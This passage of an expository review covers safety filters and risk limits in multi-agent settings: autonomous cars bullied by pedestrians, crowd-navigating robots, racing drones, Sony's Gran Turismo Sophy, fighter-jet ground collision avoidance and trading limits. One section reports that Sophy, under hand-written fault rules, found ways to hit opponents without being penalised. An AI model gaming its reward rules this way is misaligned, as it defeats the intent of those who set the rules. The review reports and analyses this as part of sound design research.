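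Fox and colleagues found that if position is the only signal of intent, optimal play by both sides must include some chance of a collision. They suggest that other kinds of signals could reduce that chance. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), a review of this line of work, describes the alternative used on many vehicles, a low-level system that stops the car when a sensor detects anything within a short distance. If every pedestrian takes full advantage of such a filter, a car in a busy area makes no progress.

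In experiments, people do take advantage of an agent that always backs off. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, built an online game in which a person and a self-driving car meet at a one-lane bridge. The car closer to the bridge has the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round minus a cent for every two seconds they took. In one group, the self-driving car always backed off to avoid a collision. Of the 18 people in that group, 16 forced it off the bridge or blocked it more than once when it had the right of way. Only 32% of the group called their own driving fair, so most knew they were taking advantage of the car.

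How readily people exploit machines may depend on culture. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that people in the United States exploited cooperative artificial agents more than they exploited humans, but people in Japan did not.

### Making aggression cost something

One response to an aggressive driver is to punish them without threatening a crash. In Cooper and colleagues' second group, if a driver bullied the car in one round, the car drove onto the bridge first in the next round and held the driver up for about 18 seconds, sounding its horn. Of the 31 people who bullied this car at least once, 14 never did it again.

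Cooper and colleagues chose the punishment by setting a cap $\theta$ on what the other driver could earn, and then finding the policy that was best for the car under that cap:

$$\max_{\pi_A} V_A(\pi_A,\pi_B^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_B(\pi_A,\pi_B^*)\le\theta,$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the payoffs to the car and the driver, and $\pi_B^*$ is the driver's best reply to the car's policy $\pi_A$. With no cap, the car's best policy was to become a bully itself and always take the bridge first. The harshest possible punishment was to block the bridge for ever, at a great cost to both. A cap of two cents produced the 18-second delay.

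The experiment did not separate the effect of the delay from that of the horn, though participants' comments suggest that the delay mattered more. A larger obstacle to using this approach on real streets is that the car punished the same person one round later, whereas the next person to meet a real car is usually a stranger. The car would also have to hold its place on a real bridge while someone drove towards it.

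The penalty can also come from outside. In the chicken example, pushing past a car that always yields earns 1, so a fine of more than 1 removes the reason to do it. If only one offender in ten has to pay, the fine must exceed 10. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) makes a similar change to a model of cyclists and self-driving cars. Under its modified payoffs, a cyclist earns at least 15 by yielding and at most 5 by riding out, so cyclists yield and cars go. The result follows directly from the chosen payoffs, and finding a real penalty that produces them is the hard part.

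Even mild discomfort might be enough. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested Sequential Chicken on a real vehicle with 27 people, who each crossed its path 20 times. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians had to take small steps so that they slowed by a similar ratio. When the two were on course to collide, the vehicle chose its speed from the model's optimal strategy. A passenger held a switch that stopped the vehicle when released.

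The pedestrians were more likely to yield the closer they got, much as the model predicts. The model fit best when it assumed that they treated a collision as no worse than losing three seconds. For a real traffic accident, Soni and Fox would expect a figure in the millions. They suggest that people were avoiding an uncomfortable invasion of their personal space as well as the collision. If so, a vehicle could deter people by coming close, without putting them in real danger. But at such a low speed people had little to fear, so the experiment cannot show what they would do in front of a normal car.

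Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts and the vehicle 43%. These shares are weak evidence of how well the strategy works, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each pedestrian loss, which pushes the results towards an even split. The experiment also had no comparison with a vehicle that always yielded.

The most telling result may be an unintended effect of the experiment's design. The passenger had to make three emergency stops. The people involved later said they had been deliberately testing the human operator and would have been less aggressive without that safety feature, so in effect they were playing against the experiment's own safety filter.

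A machine may not need to threaten people physically to get them to cooperate. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 people play a game in which both players gain from cooperating but each does better by cheating. After exchanging messages, they played with either other people or AI agents. They cooperated less with an agent that always cooperated than with humans. They cooperated about as much with an agent that balanced its own interest against the common one, and occasionally broke its promises, as they did with humans.

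Each round brought a new partner, so the occasional broken promise was not revenge on that partner. Cooperation was highest when agents broke a few promises and fell when they broke many. This is only a correlation, and the agents also differed in other ways, including how they talked. Still, it suggests that predictable caution puts an agent at a disadvantage partly because the agent is completely predictable, and an agent can be less predictable about money or priority without being less careful about collisions. Robotaxi operators have instead made their cars more assertive, as a later section describes.

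### Hiding the filter

An opponent can exploit caution only after recognising it. Marketplace's *Volvo is leaving its driverless cars unmarked to avoid bullying* (2016) reported that Volvo planned to put 100 self-driving cars on the road by 2018 and leave them unmarked, so that they looked like any other Volvo. IBTimes UK's *Autonomous Volvos will look like normal cars to prevent bullying* reported that Volvo's Erik Coelingh expected people to brake sharply in front of marked cars or put themselves in the way, but was not sure. Coelingh said that comparing marked and unmarked cars would make an interesting experiment.

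The game of chicken shows why disguise could work and when it would stop working. Suppose human drivers go rather than yield 20% of the time, and disguised self-driving cars never do. A rival who cannot tell them apart will yield as long as the average car goes more than 10% of the time. The disguise therefore protects the self-driving cars until they make up half the traffic. Beyond that point, the rival does better by pushing in front of every car, including those with human drivers.

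Disguise also fails if the car's behaviour gives it away. The drivers in Cooper and colleagues' first group did not know at first that the car would back off, but they typically found out within a few rounds. Wang and colleagues also object on ethical grounds that concealing a machine's nature makes the technology less transparent and can be deceptive. Concealment was unnecessary in their experiment anyway, because the main results were the same whether or not participants knew what they were playing with.

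### The freezing robot

A cautious robot can stop even when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called this the *freezing robot problem*. Once a crowd is complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

Uncertain predictions can make a robot freeze in a crowd. If it is unsure where each person will walk, the region it must avoid around each of them grows the further ahead it looks, until the regions cover the whole room. More accurate predictions would shrink these regions, but *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that the robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone would walk. When a group of people approach shoulder to shoulder, there is no gap between their predicted paths. In reality they would make room, but a robot that treats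 their paths as fixed cannot take this into account, and one robot drove into a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

The remedy is to predict the people and the robot together. Trautman and Krause's method starts with the paths that each would probably take alone. It then considers combinations of paths and multiplies the probability of each combination by a factor for every pair and every moment:

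$$1-\alpha\, e^{-D^2/2h^2},$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets how much space they need and $\alpha$ sets how strongly they avoid each other. The factor is close to 1 when they are far apart and falls to $1-\alpha$ when they touch. Combinations in which everyone shifts a little to avoid the others come out as the most likely, and the robot follows its own part of the best one.

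In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested planners on a robot crossing six metres of a crowded university cafeteria at lunchtime. They collected 488 runs over about three months. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. At nearly one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a human operator steering the robot remotely. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

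A human operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which probably affected how the crowd behaved. The team tried to keep the operator's presence the same for every planner, so comparisons between planners are more reliable than the absolute results.

In the cafeteria, the more cautious assumption about people made the robot slower and less safe, while a better model of them improved safety without reducing progress. Much of the loss from freezing therefore comes from overly cautious assumptions, which better design can remove. But the method works because most people in a cafeteria will let a robot through. A defender in touchdown tries to block the attacker, so an attacking robot that expects the defender to step aside will collide with it.

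## Racing and air combat

A racing rival wants to stay ahead but does not want to crash, so it falls somewhere between the cafeteria crowd and the touchdown defender. A racer therefore has to judge how close it can safely get to a rival that is trying to beat it.

### Drones that learn to race each other

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained small drones to race through seven gates on a 75-metre indoor circuit at up to 22 metres per second. The drones have no safety filter, so nothing overrides their commands during a race, and any caution they show comes from training.

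The study compared five ways of training:

- **Single-agent** policies train alone for the fastest possible lap and cannot observe other drones.
- **Independent** policies train in groups of four, each observing the other three.
- **Self-play** policies train against saved earlier versions of themselves.
- **League-play** policies also train mostly against their earlier versions, but a quarter of the time they face opponents from a fixed pool of 20 single-agent and independent policies.
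- A variant of league play uses a simpler neural network that copes badly when the number of opponents changes.

Geles and colleagues took four policies from each method, drew 1,000 line-ups of four from these 20, and ran each line-up 64 times in simulation. In these 64,000 races, the single-agent policies had the fastest average lap, at 4.93 seconds. League play averaged 4.96 seconds, independent training 5.02 and self-play 5.06. League-play drones completed more of the race than any others. Over three laps, their caution put them 0.09 seconds, or about 1.4 metres of track, behind the single-agent drones.

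The single-agent policies crashed in most of their races. They still took the largest share of first places.

The study's crash rates of 77.99% for single-agent policies and 23.30% for league play come from a separate test, in which each policy raced copies of itself. They are averages over fields of one to eight drones. Identical single-agent drones choose the same line, so in four-drone races they had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate. In the mixed races, most of their rivals had learned to avoid other drones. Ignoring other drones therefore works best when few rivals do the same, as with never swerving in the game of chicken.

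### The scoring rule decides which policy is better

Geles and colleagues note that the speed-only policies may be better if only first place counts, while league play is better under any scoring that rewards consistent finishing. Suppose a bold drone wins 40% of its races and crashes in the rest, while a steady drone wins 25%, comes second in 35% and third in 25%, and crashes in 15%. The bold drone is better if only wins count. If the first three places earn 10, 6 and 3 points, the bold drone averages 4.0 points a race and the steady one 5.35.

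If third place earns half as much as second, second place needs to be worth only about a third of a win for the steady drone to earn more on average. This is the effect of rank-based payoffs described earlier. A league can use it to make a reckless policy unprofitable without inspecting anyone's software.

The designers can also adjust the policy. During training, a drone pays a penalty whenever its nearest rival is within 20 centimetres:

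$$(\lambda v+1)\,e^{-7\tilde d},\qquad \tilde d=\frac{\text{distance}-10\text{ cm}}{10\text{ cm}},$$

where $v$ is its speed in metres per second and $\lambda$ is the *proximity coefficient*. Ten centimetres counts as a collision. At that distance and 20 metres per second, the penalty is 1.2 with $\lambda=0.01$ and 3 with $\lambda=0.1$. It halves with one extra centimetre of space, so it matters only in very close passes. The coefficient also scales the part of the collision penalty that grows with speed.

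In the study's supplement, lower coefficients produced faster but riskier flying, and higher ones produced slower, safer flying. Geles and colleagues chose 0.01, and with four drones racing, the drones completed over 89% of the race on average. A team that needed to win regardless of the risk could choose a lower value. The coefficient sets a penalty for risk, like the fixed penalty in PPOCost, so changing it requires retraining the drone, whereas a filter's threshold can be changed between races.

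### Racing a champion

The league-play policy also flew real drones against Marvin Schaepper, five times Swiss national drone racing champion. The table gives the average share of the three laps that each side completed before crashing:

| Race | Drones | Champion |
|---|---|---|
| Flying alone | 100% | 100% |
| One drone against the champion (5 races) | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against the champion (4 races) | 92% | 58% |

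The drones finished ahead of Schaepper in every race except one, in which two of them collided and he came second. Schaepper said that falling behind early often forces a human pilot onto riskier lines. The theory of rank-based contests predicts the same for anyone who is trailing.

Geles and colleagues conclude that their drones keep the same safety margins whether leading or trailing. But the drones rarely trailed the human, so the nine races are weak evidence of how they would respond to a faster opponent. The sensing was also unequal, since a 42-camera motion-capture system gave the drones every competitor's position, while the human pilot, Schaepper, flew using the view from an onboard camera.

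A trained agent's caution can depend on whether it has a rival. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), a drone reached 9.9 metres per second against a rival that was still flying but only 8.7 after the rival had crashed, and it passed the final gate at 5.4 metres per second instead of 8.3. The crashed rival could no longer take the remaining rewards, so extra speed could only put them at risk.

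### Gran Turismo Sophy

Sony AI had met the same problem a few years earlier with Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent trained to beat the best human players of a PlayStation racing game. Its first versions lost reward for every collision, whoever caused it. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), these versions sometimes braked needlessly near other cars or gave way when one approached. To show the effect clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties, and it pulled over, waited for everyone to pass, and drove round the track alone.

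The team next tried to penalise only collisions that were the agent's fault. Human stewards judge fault in these races. Sony AI had too few labelled examples to train a model of their judgement, so it wrote rules by hand. Under every version of the rules, the agent found ways to hit opponents without being penalised. Just over a week before the agent's first public event, in July 2021, test drivers warned that it would be thrown out for poor sportsmanship.

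The solution combined a small penalty for any contact with larger ones for clear offences. The penalty for hitting a car from behind grew with the square of the speed difference, so a collision at a difference of 10 metres per second drew four times the penalty of one at 5. On one track, a further penalty covered collisions that were probably the agent's fault, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. The general contact penalty closed the loopholes but was too small to make the agent avoid other cars.

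Sophy's cars narrowly lost the July event on team score. They received two collision infractions and one warning, while the human drivers received one infraction. Michael Spranger of Sony AI told Digital Trends that Sophy lost because it was too timid. After further improvements, Sophy won the second event in October.

The right penalty depended on how well the agent could drive. The early agents had become timid under a penalty for any collision, but the later ones stayed competitive under a small one. Sony AI attributes this to better driving near other cars and better training opponents. It tested the effect of opponents by training five new agents against each of three groups and racing them against the October version of Sophy:

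- Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers had middling scores and caused many collisions.
- Agents trained against aggressive opponents learned that being near another car usually ends in a crash. They avoided other cars and were uncompetitive.
- Agents trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents did best on both score and collisions.

The third group did not have to trade one for the other, so the first two groups were below the trade-off curve. A team that looked only at the timid agents might have concluded that the collision penalty was too high, when the problem was the training opponents.

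### A filter that works with the driver

Penalties like these shape an agent before the race. *Safety with Agency*, the study of driver assistance mentioned at the start, tested filters that act during it, with people at the wheel. Oh and colleagues used Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator, and trained a neural network to estimate the safety margin $V(x)$ of each state $x$. A second quantity, $Q(x,u)$, is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it takes action $u$ now and then drives as safely as possible. The filter allows the driver's action if

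$$Q(x,u)\ge\gamma V(x).$$

Otherwise, the filter tries 2,000 mixtures of the driver's action and the fallback's, and uses the acceptable one closest to the driver's action. With $\gamma=0.7$, the car may use up at most 30% of its remaining margin in one step. The simulator takes 30 steps a second, so a driver can use up half the margin in about a fifteenth of a second. Oh and colleagues chose 0.7 because it felt right in their own trial drives.

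They compared this filter with a *last-resort filter*, a value-based filter that takes over completely once the margin reaches zero. Both used the same estimate of the margin, so any difference came from how each filter intervened.

The 83 volunteers raced a powerful BMW against a slower Mazda on the Silverstone circuit. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten with their group's filter or no filter, then another five without help. In the middle session, participants knew only that they might receive assistance. The groups had 29, 29 and 25 members with similar experience. The average participant had driven a car but had little or no racing experience.

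With the new filter, drivers had almost no failures, and they left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. The differences in collisions were not statistically significant. The new filter intervened for 30.3% of driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its average correction was smaller (0.184 compared with 0.305). Drivers felt significantly more in control with the new filter than with the last-resort filter, and slightly but not significantly less in control than unassisted drivers.

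Only the new filter's group averaged under three minutes a lap, although the differences in lap time were not significant either. After each failure the simulator put the car back on the track at a standstill, so drivers saved a lot of time by staying on the track. The filter helps novices most in this way. An expert who rarely leaves the track has less to gain from it and may lose more time to its corrections, but the study did not test enough experts to tell.

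When the filters were switched off for the last session, both assisted groups slowed down, while the unassisted group kept improving. Oh and colleagues suggest that drivers may have come to rely on the filter, but these differences could also be due to chance.

The designers wanted the filter to allow overtaking, so they trained it with the other cars as part of the environment, not as adversaries that might swerve at any moment.

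### Filters on real cars at the limit of grip

How much a filter restricts a driver also depends on how failure is defined. Ordinary stability control keeps a car well within the range where it is stable by itself, which rules out drifting, although skilled drivers can drift safely. In *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025) set the limit close to the point where a slide becomes unrecoverable. In one simulation, the driver applied far too much power at the start of a drift. The filter cut up to 678 of the 856 newton-metres of torque and steered into the slide, and the car settled into a stable drift. The filter also kept a real car drifting under control in experiments.

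The filter in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) predicts further ahead. On an oval track, it slowed a real car before a turn instead of intervening only when the car reached the edge.

Such filters need an accurate estimate of the tyres' grip. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained a filter that takes the coefficient of friction as an input, then gave it wrong values in simulation. The true coefficient was 0.92. The car stayed on the track when the error was about 0.1 or less, but left it in 43% of runs when the value was 0.2 too high and in 40% when it was 0.2 too low.

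The second result differs from the earlier braking example, where underestimating grip only made the car slow, because a cornering car needs the right steering as well as enough braking. Commands suited to a slippery road can take it off a grippy one. On a more slippery road, with a true friction coefficient of 0.72, overestimating the coefficient by 0.2 caused failures in 73% of runs, compared with 17% when it was underestimated by the same amount.

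A filter can also allow for uncertainty about grip by assuming the worst case within a range of values. When the range extended 10% either side of the estimate, this caution reduced the average speed on unfamiliar tracks by 3%, from 13.07 to 12.66 metres per second.

Sahin and colleagues then put the filter on a full-size car and asked a professional driver to try to leave the track. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time and kept the car's centre of gravity inside the limits in every session. With an automatic racing controller, lap times differed by 3.1% between three versions of the filter. This does not measure how much the filter slowed the car, because there was no unfiltered lap to compare. The team had deliberately tuned the controller to drive too fast for the track, and in simulation it left the track on every unfiltered run.

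*Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026) compares one controller with and without a safety filter. Adding the filter raised the average time from 40.4 to 40.6 seconds and lowered the average number of collisions from 0.4 to 0.2. The slowdown is small, but with only five recorded laps, the safety gain may be a single collision.

### Changing the threshold during a race

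A fixed threshold has to suit an empty straight as well as a crowded bend. Jardali and colleagues, whose sweep of fixed settings appeared earlier, also trained a policy that chooses the setting at every control step. The table combines their four tracks, with 25 episodes on each:

| Share of margin the car may use per step | Episodes without a crash or leaving the track | Overtakes |
|---|---|---|
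| 0.15 | 53% | 1,337 |
| 0.30 | 58% | 1,462 |
| 0.50 | 58% | 1,400 |
| 0.70 | 57% | 1,470 |
| Safest fixed setting for each track | 69% | 1,559 |
| Chosen by the learned policy | 67% | 1,633 |

The learned policy was usually stricter near other cars and looser when it had space. It did about as well as the best fixed setting for each track, chosen in hindsight, although it had trained on only one of the four tracks. With 100 episodes, its nine-point lead over the best single setting could be due to chance, and some of its extra overtakes came from lasting longer before a crash.

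The planner, which decides which side to pass on, affected the success rate more than the choice of threshold did. When Jardali and colleagues removed the planner in a smaller test, the success rate fell from 50% to 20% with the learned threshold and from 60% to 10% with a fixed one. Without the planner, the car often wavered between left and right until it crashed or left the track.

*Driving Context-guided Model Predictive Planning and Control for Autonomous Car Racing* (2026) instead switches the planner's priority from the fastest lap when the car is alone to smoother control when it overtakes. In a simulated pass, the switch reduced the peak steering rate from 0.11 to 0.036 radians per second. The system also made two overtakes in the final event of the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League.

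An automatic rule can also loosen a threshold too far. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) trains a real car with a filter that ends the run if the car points too far away from its intended path. The permitted angle grows by a fixed amount after each clean lap and shrinks by the same amount each time the car leaves the track, so the limit starts strict and relaxes as the car improves. But if the rule ran indefinitely and a wider angle made the car more likely to leave the track, the angle would stop growing only when the car left the track as often as it completed a clean lap. If the angle instead shrank by nine times the fixed amount, it would settle where the car left the track once for every nine clean laps.

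### What racing leagues allow

Leagues for full-size driverless cars limit overtaking because crashes are expensive. *FSDP* (2025) contrasts them with F1TENTH, a competition for small model cars in which overtaking is unrestricted.

At the Indy Autonomous Challenge in Las Vegas in January 2022, two cars took turns leading at a set speed and overtaking, and the speed rose until one of them failed. The team from the Polytechnic University of Milan won the final when its rival from the Technical University of Munich spun. The format rewards the car that can go closest to its limit, but it removes much of the danger posed by the other car, because that car's behaviour is fixed in advance.

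Right-of-way rules have a similar effect in ordinary racing. *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) turns the rules of real autonomous competitions into mathematical constraints that limit how far the leading car may move sideways while another is passing. A planner that accounts for this limit can attempt passes that would be too dangerous against a car free to swerve. In the paper's tests, it did better than planners that assume a fixed path for the opponent. The rule enlarges the safe set for the car behind without changing that car's filter.

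A rule can also stop the race. When the leading car spun in the Abu Dhabi league's first four-car race, in April 2024, officials showed a yellow flag, which forbids overtaking. Cars behind the leader stopped because they could not continue without passing it. A human driver would have expected the officials to resolve the problem.

### From simulated dogfights to a real fighter

In August 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents from eight teams fought each other in simulated F-16 fighters armed only with guns. The winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0.

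The agent often flew straight at its opponent and fired as the two closed. US Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because of the collision risk, and require aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart. If two fighters fly toward each other, each at 200 metres per second, they close the last 500 feet in less than 0.4 seconds, which leaves a pilot almost no time to correct a mistake. A collision in the simulator hurt nobody, so the agent had much less reason to avoid such attacks than a pilot trained for years under those rules.

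The 5–0 score does not show how much the rules disadvantage a pilot, though, because the agent also had exact information about its opponent's position, and the human flew without the physical sensations of a real aircraft.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to real flights in the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. AI agents first flew it in December 2022 and faced a crewed F-16 in September 2023. The tests started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

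This time the agents had to follow the training rules, including the minimum separation and a minimum altitude. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights. The human opponent flew under the same rules, so neither side could use a manoeuvre forbidden to the other. The Air Force did not say who won, and there is no public comparison of the agents with and without the rules.

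### A filter that waits until the last moment

Many F-16s already carry a safety filter for their human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground, usually because the pilot has lost consciousness or become disoriented. Its designers required it first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. They therefore accepted that it would not prevent some crashes if doing so meant interrupting normal flying.

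It works like the rollout filters described earlier. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity (5 g), and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. It takes over only when that path would barely clear the ground. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then.

A simple calculation shows how much room this leaves. If an aircraft dives at speed $v$ and angle $\theta$ and pulls up at $n$ g without changing speed, it loses a height of

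$$\Delta h=\frac{v^2}{g}\ln\frac{n-\cos\theta}{n-1}$$

before it flies level, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. In a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, a 5 g recovery takes 134 metres, ignoring the time needed to roll upright and start the pull. A system that acted two seconds earlier would step in at 334 metres. A pilot who dives at a target and plans to pull up at 250 metres would never notice the late system, but the early one would interrupt every attack.

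Even the late system intervenes earlier than it has to. An F-16 can pull 9 g and recover within 68 metres, so between 68 and 134 metres the system takes over although a harder pull could still save the aircraft. This margin is small, and few pilots would choose to fly that low. Pilots can also override the recovery.

The US Air Force began using the system on its F-16s in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system recovered the aircraft from a steep dive. When the F-35 received a version in 2019, its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with preventing seven F-16 crashes and saving eight pilots. The system does not prevent collisions between aircraft, and it switches off when the landing gear is down because a landing would otherwise trigger it.

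## Trading under risk limits

Traders can't avoid risk the way pilots can avoid flying near the ground on most missions, because any position that earns a return can also lose money. Suppose a trader invests $x$ times their capital in an asset whose return above the interest rate averages $\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The trader earns $x\mu$ above interest on average, with a standard deviation of $x\sigma$, so a rule that halves $x$ halves both. If $\mu$ is 6%, cutting $x$ from 2 to 1 lowers the average return above interest from 12% to 6%. A more accurate filter cannot recover the lost return if the permitted exposure stays the same.

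Even a firm that doesn't bet on prices needs some exposure. Market makers continuously offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and they earn the difference. They can't do this without sometimes holding inventory. *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (Jafree, Jain and Firoozye, 2025) explains that they face inventory risk (the price moves while they hold a large position) and adverse selection (the other side of the trade knows more than they do).

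### Limits as filters

Besides the position and value-at-risk limits described earlier, trading firms use drawdown triggers, conditional value-at-risk limits and kill switches:

| Limit | What it monitors | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Position limit | Size of the position after the proposed trade | Rejects the order |
| Drawdown trigger | Fall in capital from its highest point | Sells some or all positions |
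| Value-at-risk (VaR) limit | Loss that the firm should exceed on only, say, one day in 100 | Blocks trades that raise the estimate above a cap |
| Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) limit | Average loss on those worst days | Blocks trades that raise the estimate above a cap |
| Kill switch | Order rate, losses or an operator's command | Cancels open orders and blocks new ones |

The fallbacks in trading are less effective than a car's brakes. Selling requires a buyer, and prices can jump past the threshold. If a firm holds three times its capital in shares and the market opens 8% lower, it has lost 24% of its capital before a 10% drawdown trigger can sell anything. A kill switch stops new trades but leaves existing positions open, so the firm can keep losing money.

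A drawdown trigger that sells everything once the loss reaches its limit also ends any chance of recovery. Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, found a smoother rule for an investor whose wealth must never fall more than a set share below its peak. The investor keeps the amount at risk proportional to the capital above that floor. With a peak of 100 and a floor of 80, a loss of 10 from the peak halves the amount at risk. The rule resembles a control barrier function, with the capital above the floor as the margin.

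### How much to bet

Suppose an agent can bet repeatedly at even money and wins 60% of the time. Staking everything gives the highest average wealth, but the agent is still solvent after ten rounds with probability 0.6%. In 1956 John Kelly proposed maximising the average logarithm of wealth instead, which gives the fastest long-run growth. For a stake of a fraction $f$ of current wealth, the growth rate per round is

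$$G(f)=0.6\ln(1+f)+0.4\ln(1-f),$$

which is highest at $f=0.2$. For a bet that wins with probability $p$ and pays $r$ times the stake, the best fraction is $(rp-(1-p))/r$.

There is also a simple approximation for the risk. If wealth moved continuously, an agent staking $c$ times the Kelly fraction would at some point fall to a fraction $x$ of its starting wealth with probability $x^{2/c-1}$, as long as $c$ is below 2. For the 60% bet, this gives:

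| Stake | Growth per round | Chance of ever halving |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.88% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1.50% | 12.5% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 2.01% | 50% |
| 30% | 1.47% | 79% |
| 40% | −0.24% | 100% |

Tightening the limit on the stake makes the agent both safer and richer in the long run until the limit reaches 20%, the Kelly stake. Any further tightening still makes the agent safer but slows its growth. The price of the threshold, measured in lost growth, is close to zero near the Kelly stake and rises as the limit tightens. Cutting the stake from 20% to 10% reduces growth by a quarter and the risk of losing half the capital by three-quarters.

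An owner who shuts the agent down once it has lost half its money will therefore shut down a full Kelly bettor half the time, even though its strategy is sound. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, build such a limit into the choice of stake. They maximise growth while requiring that the chance of wealth ever falling below a fraction $\alpha$ of its starting value stays under $\beta$. That condition is hard to handle directly, so they replace it with a stricter one:

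$$\mathbb{E}\big[R^{-\lambda}\big]\le 1,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln\beta}{\ln\alpha},$$

where $R$ is the factor by which wealth changes in one round.

To see why this works, suppose $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, so that $\lambda=3.32$. If wealth $W$ starts at 1, so does $W^{-3.32}$, and the condition keeps this quantity from rising on average. If wealth ever halves, the quantity reaches $2^{3.32}=10$. A positive quantity that starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10, so wealth has at most a one in ten chance of ever halving.

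For the 60% bet, the rule permits a stake of 9.3%, which gives growth of 1.43% a round. The condition is convex, so a computer can find the best stakes quickly even with many bets at once. It is slightly stricter than the original requirement, so any stake it allows is guaranteed to meet that requirement, but it can forbid some stakes that were acceptable.

The guarantee assumes that the agent knows its odds. If the true chance of winning is 55%, the Kelly stake is 10%. An agent that believes the chance is 60% will stake 20%, and its growth will be roughly zero. A 10% cap would raise that growth to 0.50% a round. Professional gamblers often stake only part of the Kelly fraction because they may have misjudged their odds.

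Language models seem to need such a cap. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave leading models of early 2026 a bankroll, historical data and real bookmakers' odds, and had them bet through a simulated 2023–24 English Premier League season. The score was the growth in log wealth. Every model lost money on average over five runs. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average return of −8%. Only three of the 25 runs ended in profit, and several models went broke.

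The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% made the task hard, but the rules required only one bet per matchday and allowed bets of a penny. A model with no advantage could have bet pennies, lost almost nothing and beaten every model's average. A strict stake limit would therefore have improved these agents' performance.

### What a value-at-risk limit rewards

A VaR limit restricts how often losses exceed a level, but not how large those losses are. Suppose a contract earns 1 with probability 99.5% and loses 100 otherwise. It makes money on average, and its 99% VaR shows no loss because the loss occurs less than 1% of the time. A VaR limit would let a trader buy any number of these contracts. The 99% CVaR is 49.5 per contract, so a CVaR limit would cap how many the trader could buy. The VaR estimate also depends on the model used to calculate it, and a new model can lower the estimate while the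 positions stay the same, as JPMorgan's did in 2012.

*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) showed that a VaR limit can not only miss such losses but also lead a rational trader to take larger ones. In the paper's model, the trader can buy a payoff in any future state of the market, and the firm checks the limit only at the end of the period. A payoff in a crash is expensive relative to the crash's probability, because everyone wants money then.

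An example with three states shows the effect. A trader has 100 and, like a Kelly bettor, maximises the average logarithm of final wealth. A payoff of 1 costs 0.50 today if it arrives in a good market, 0.375 in a poor one and 0.125 in a crash. The table gives the trader's final wealth in each state:

| Rule | Good (70%) | Poor (25%) | Crash (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 140 | 67 | 40 |
| VaR limit: at most a 5% chance of any loss | 117 | 100 | 33 |
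| CVaR limit: average loss in the worst 5% at most 50 | 138 | 66 | 50 |

To satisfy the VaR limit, the trader has to avoid a loss in the poor market but may still lose any amount in the crash. The trader pays for the extra protection in the poor market partly by accepting a lower payoff in the crash. The 95% VaR improves from 33 to 0, while the loss in the crash grows from 60 to 67. The CVaR limit applies to the crash itself, so the trader has to reduce that loss. Basak and Shapiro propose a similar remedy, which limits the expected size of losses, weighted by what it costs to insure against them.

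This result depends heavily on how often the firm checks. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* (Cuoco, He and Isaenko, 2008) assumes that the firm recalculates VaR continually from current positions, as trading firms commonly do. Under that assumption, a VaR limit always reduces exposure and makes extreme losses less likely, and any CVaR limit has an equivalent VaR limit. But the model also assumes that prices move continuously, without sudden jumps. Frequent checks would not reveal the risk in the contract above, which has a VaR of zero every day until the disaster happens. The case against VaR is therefore strongest for traders who can sell options or insurance.

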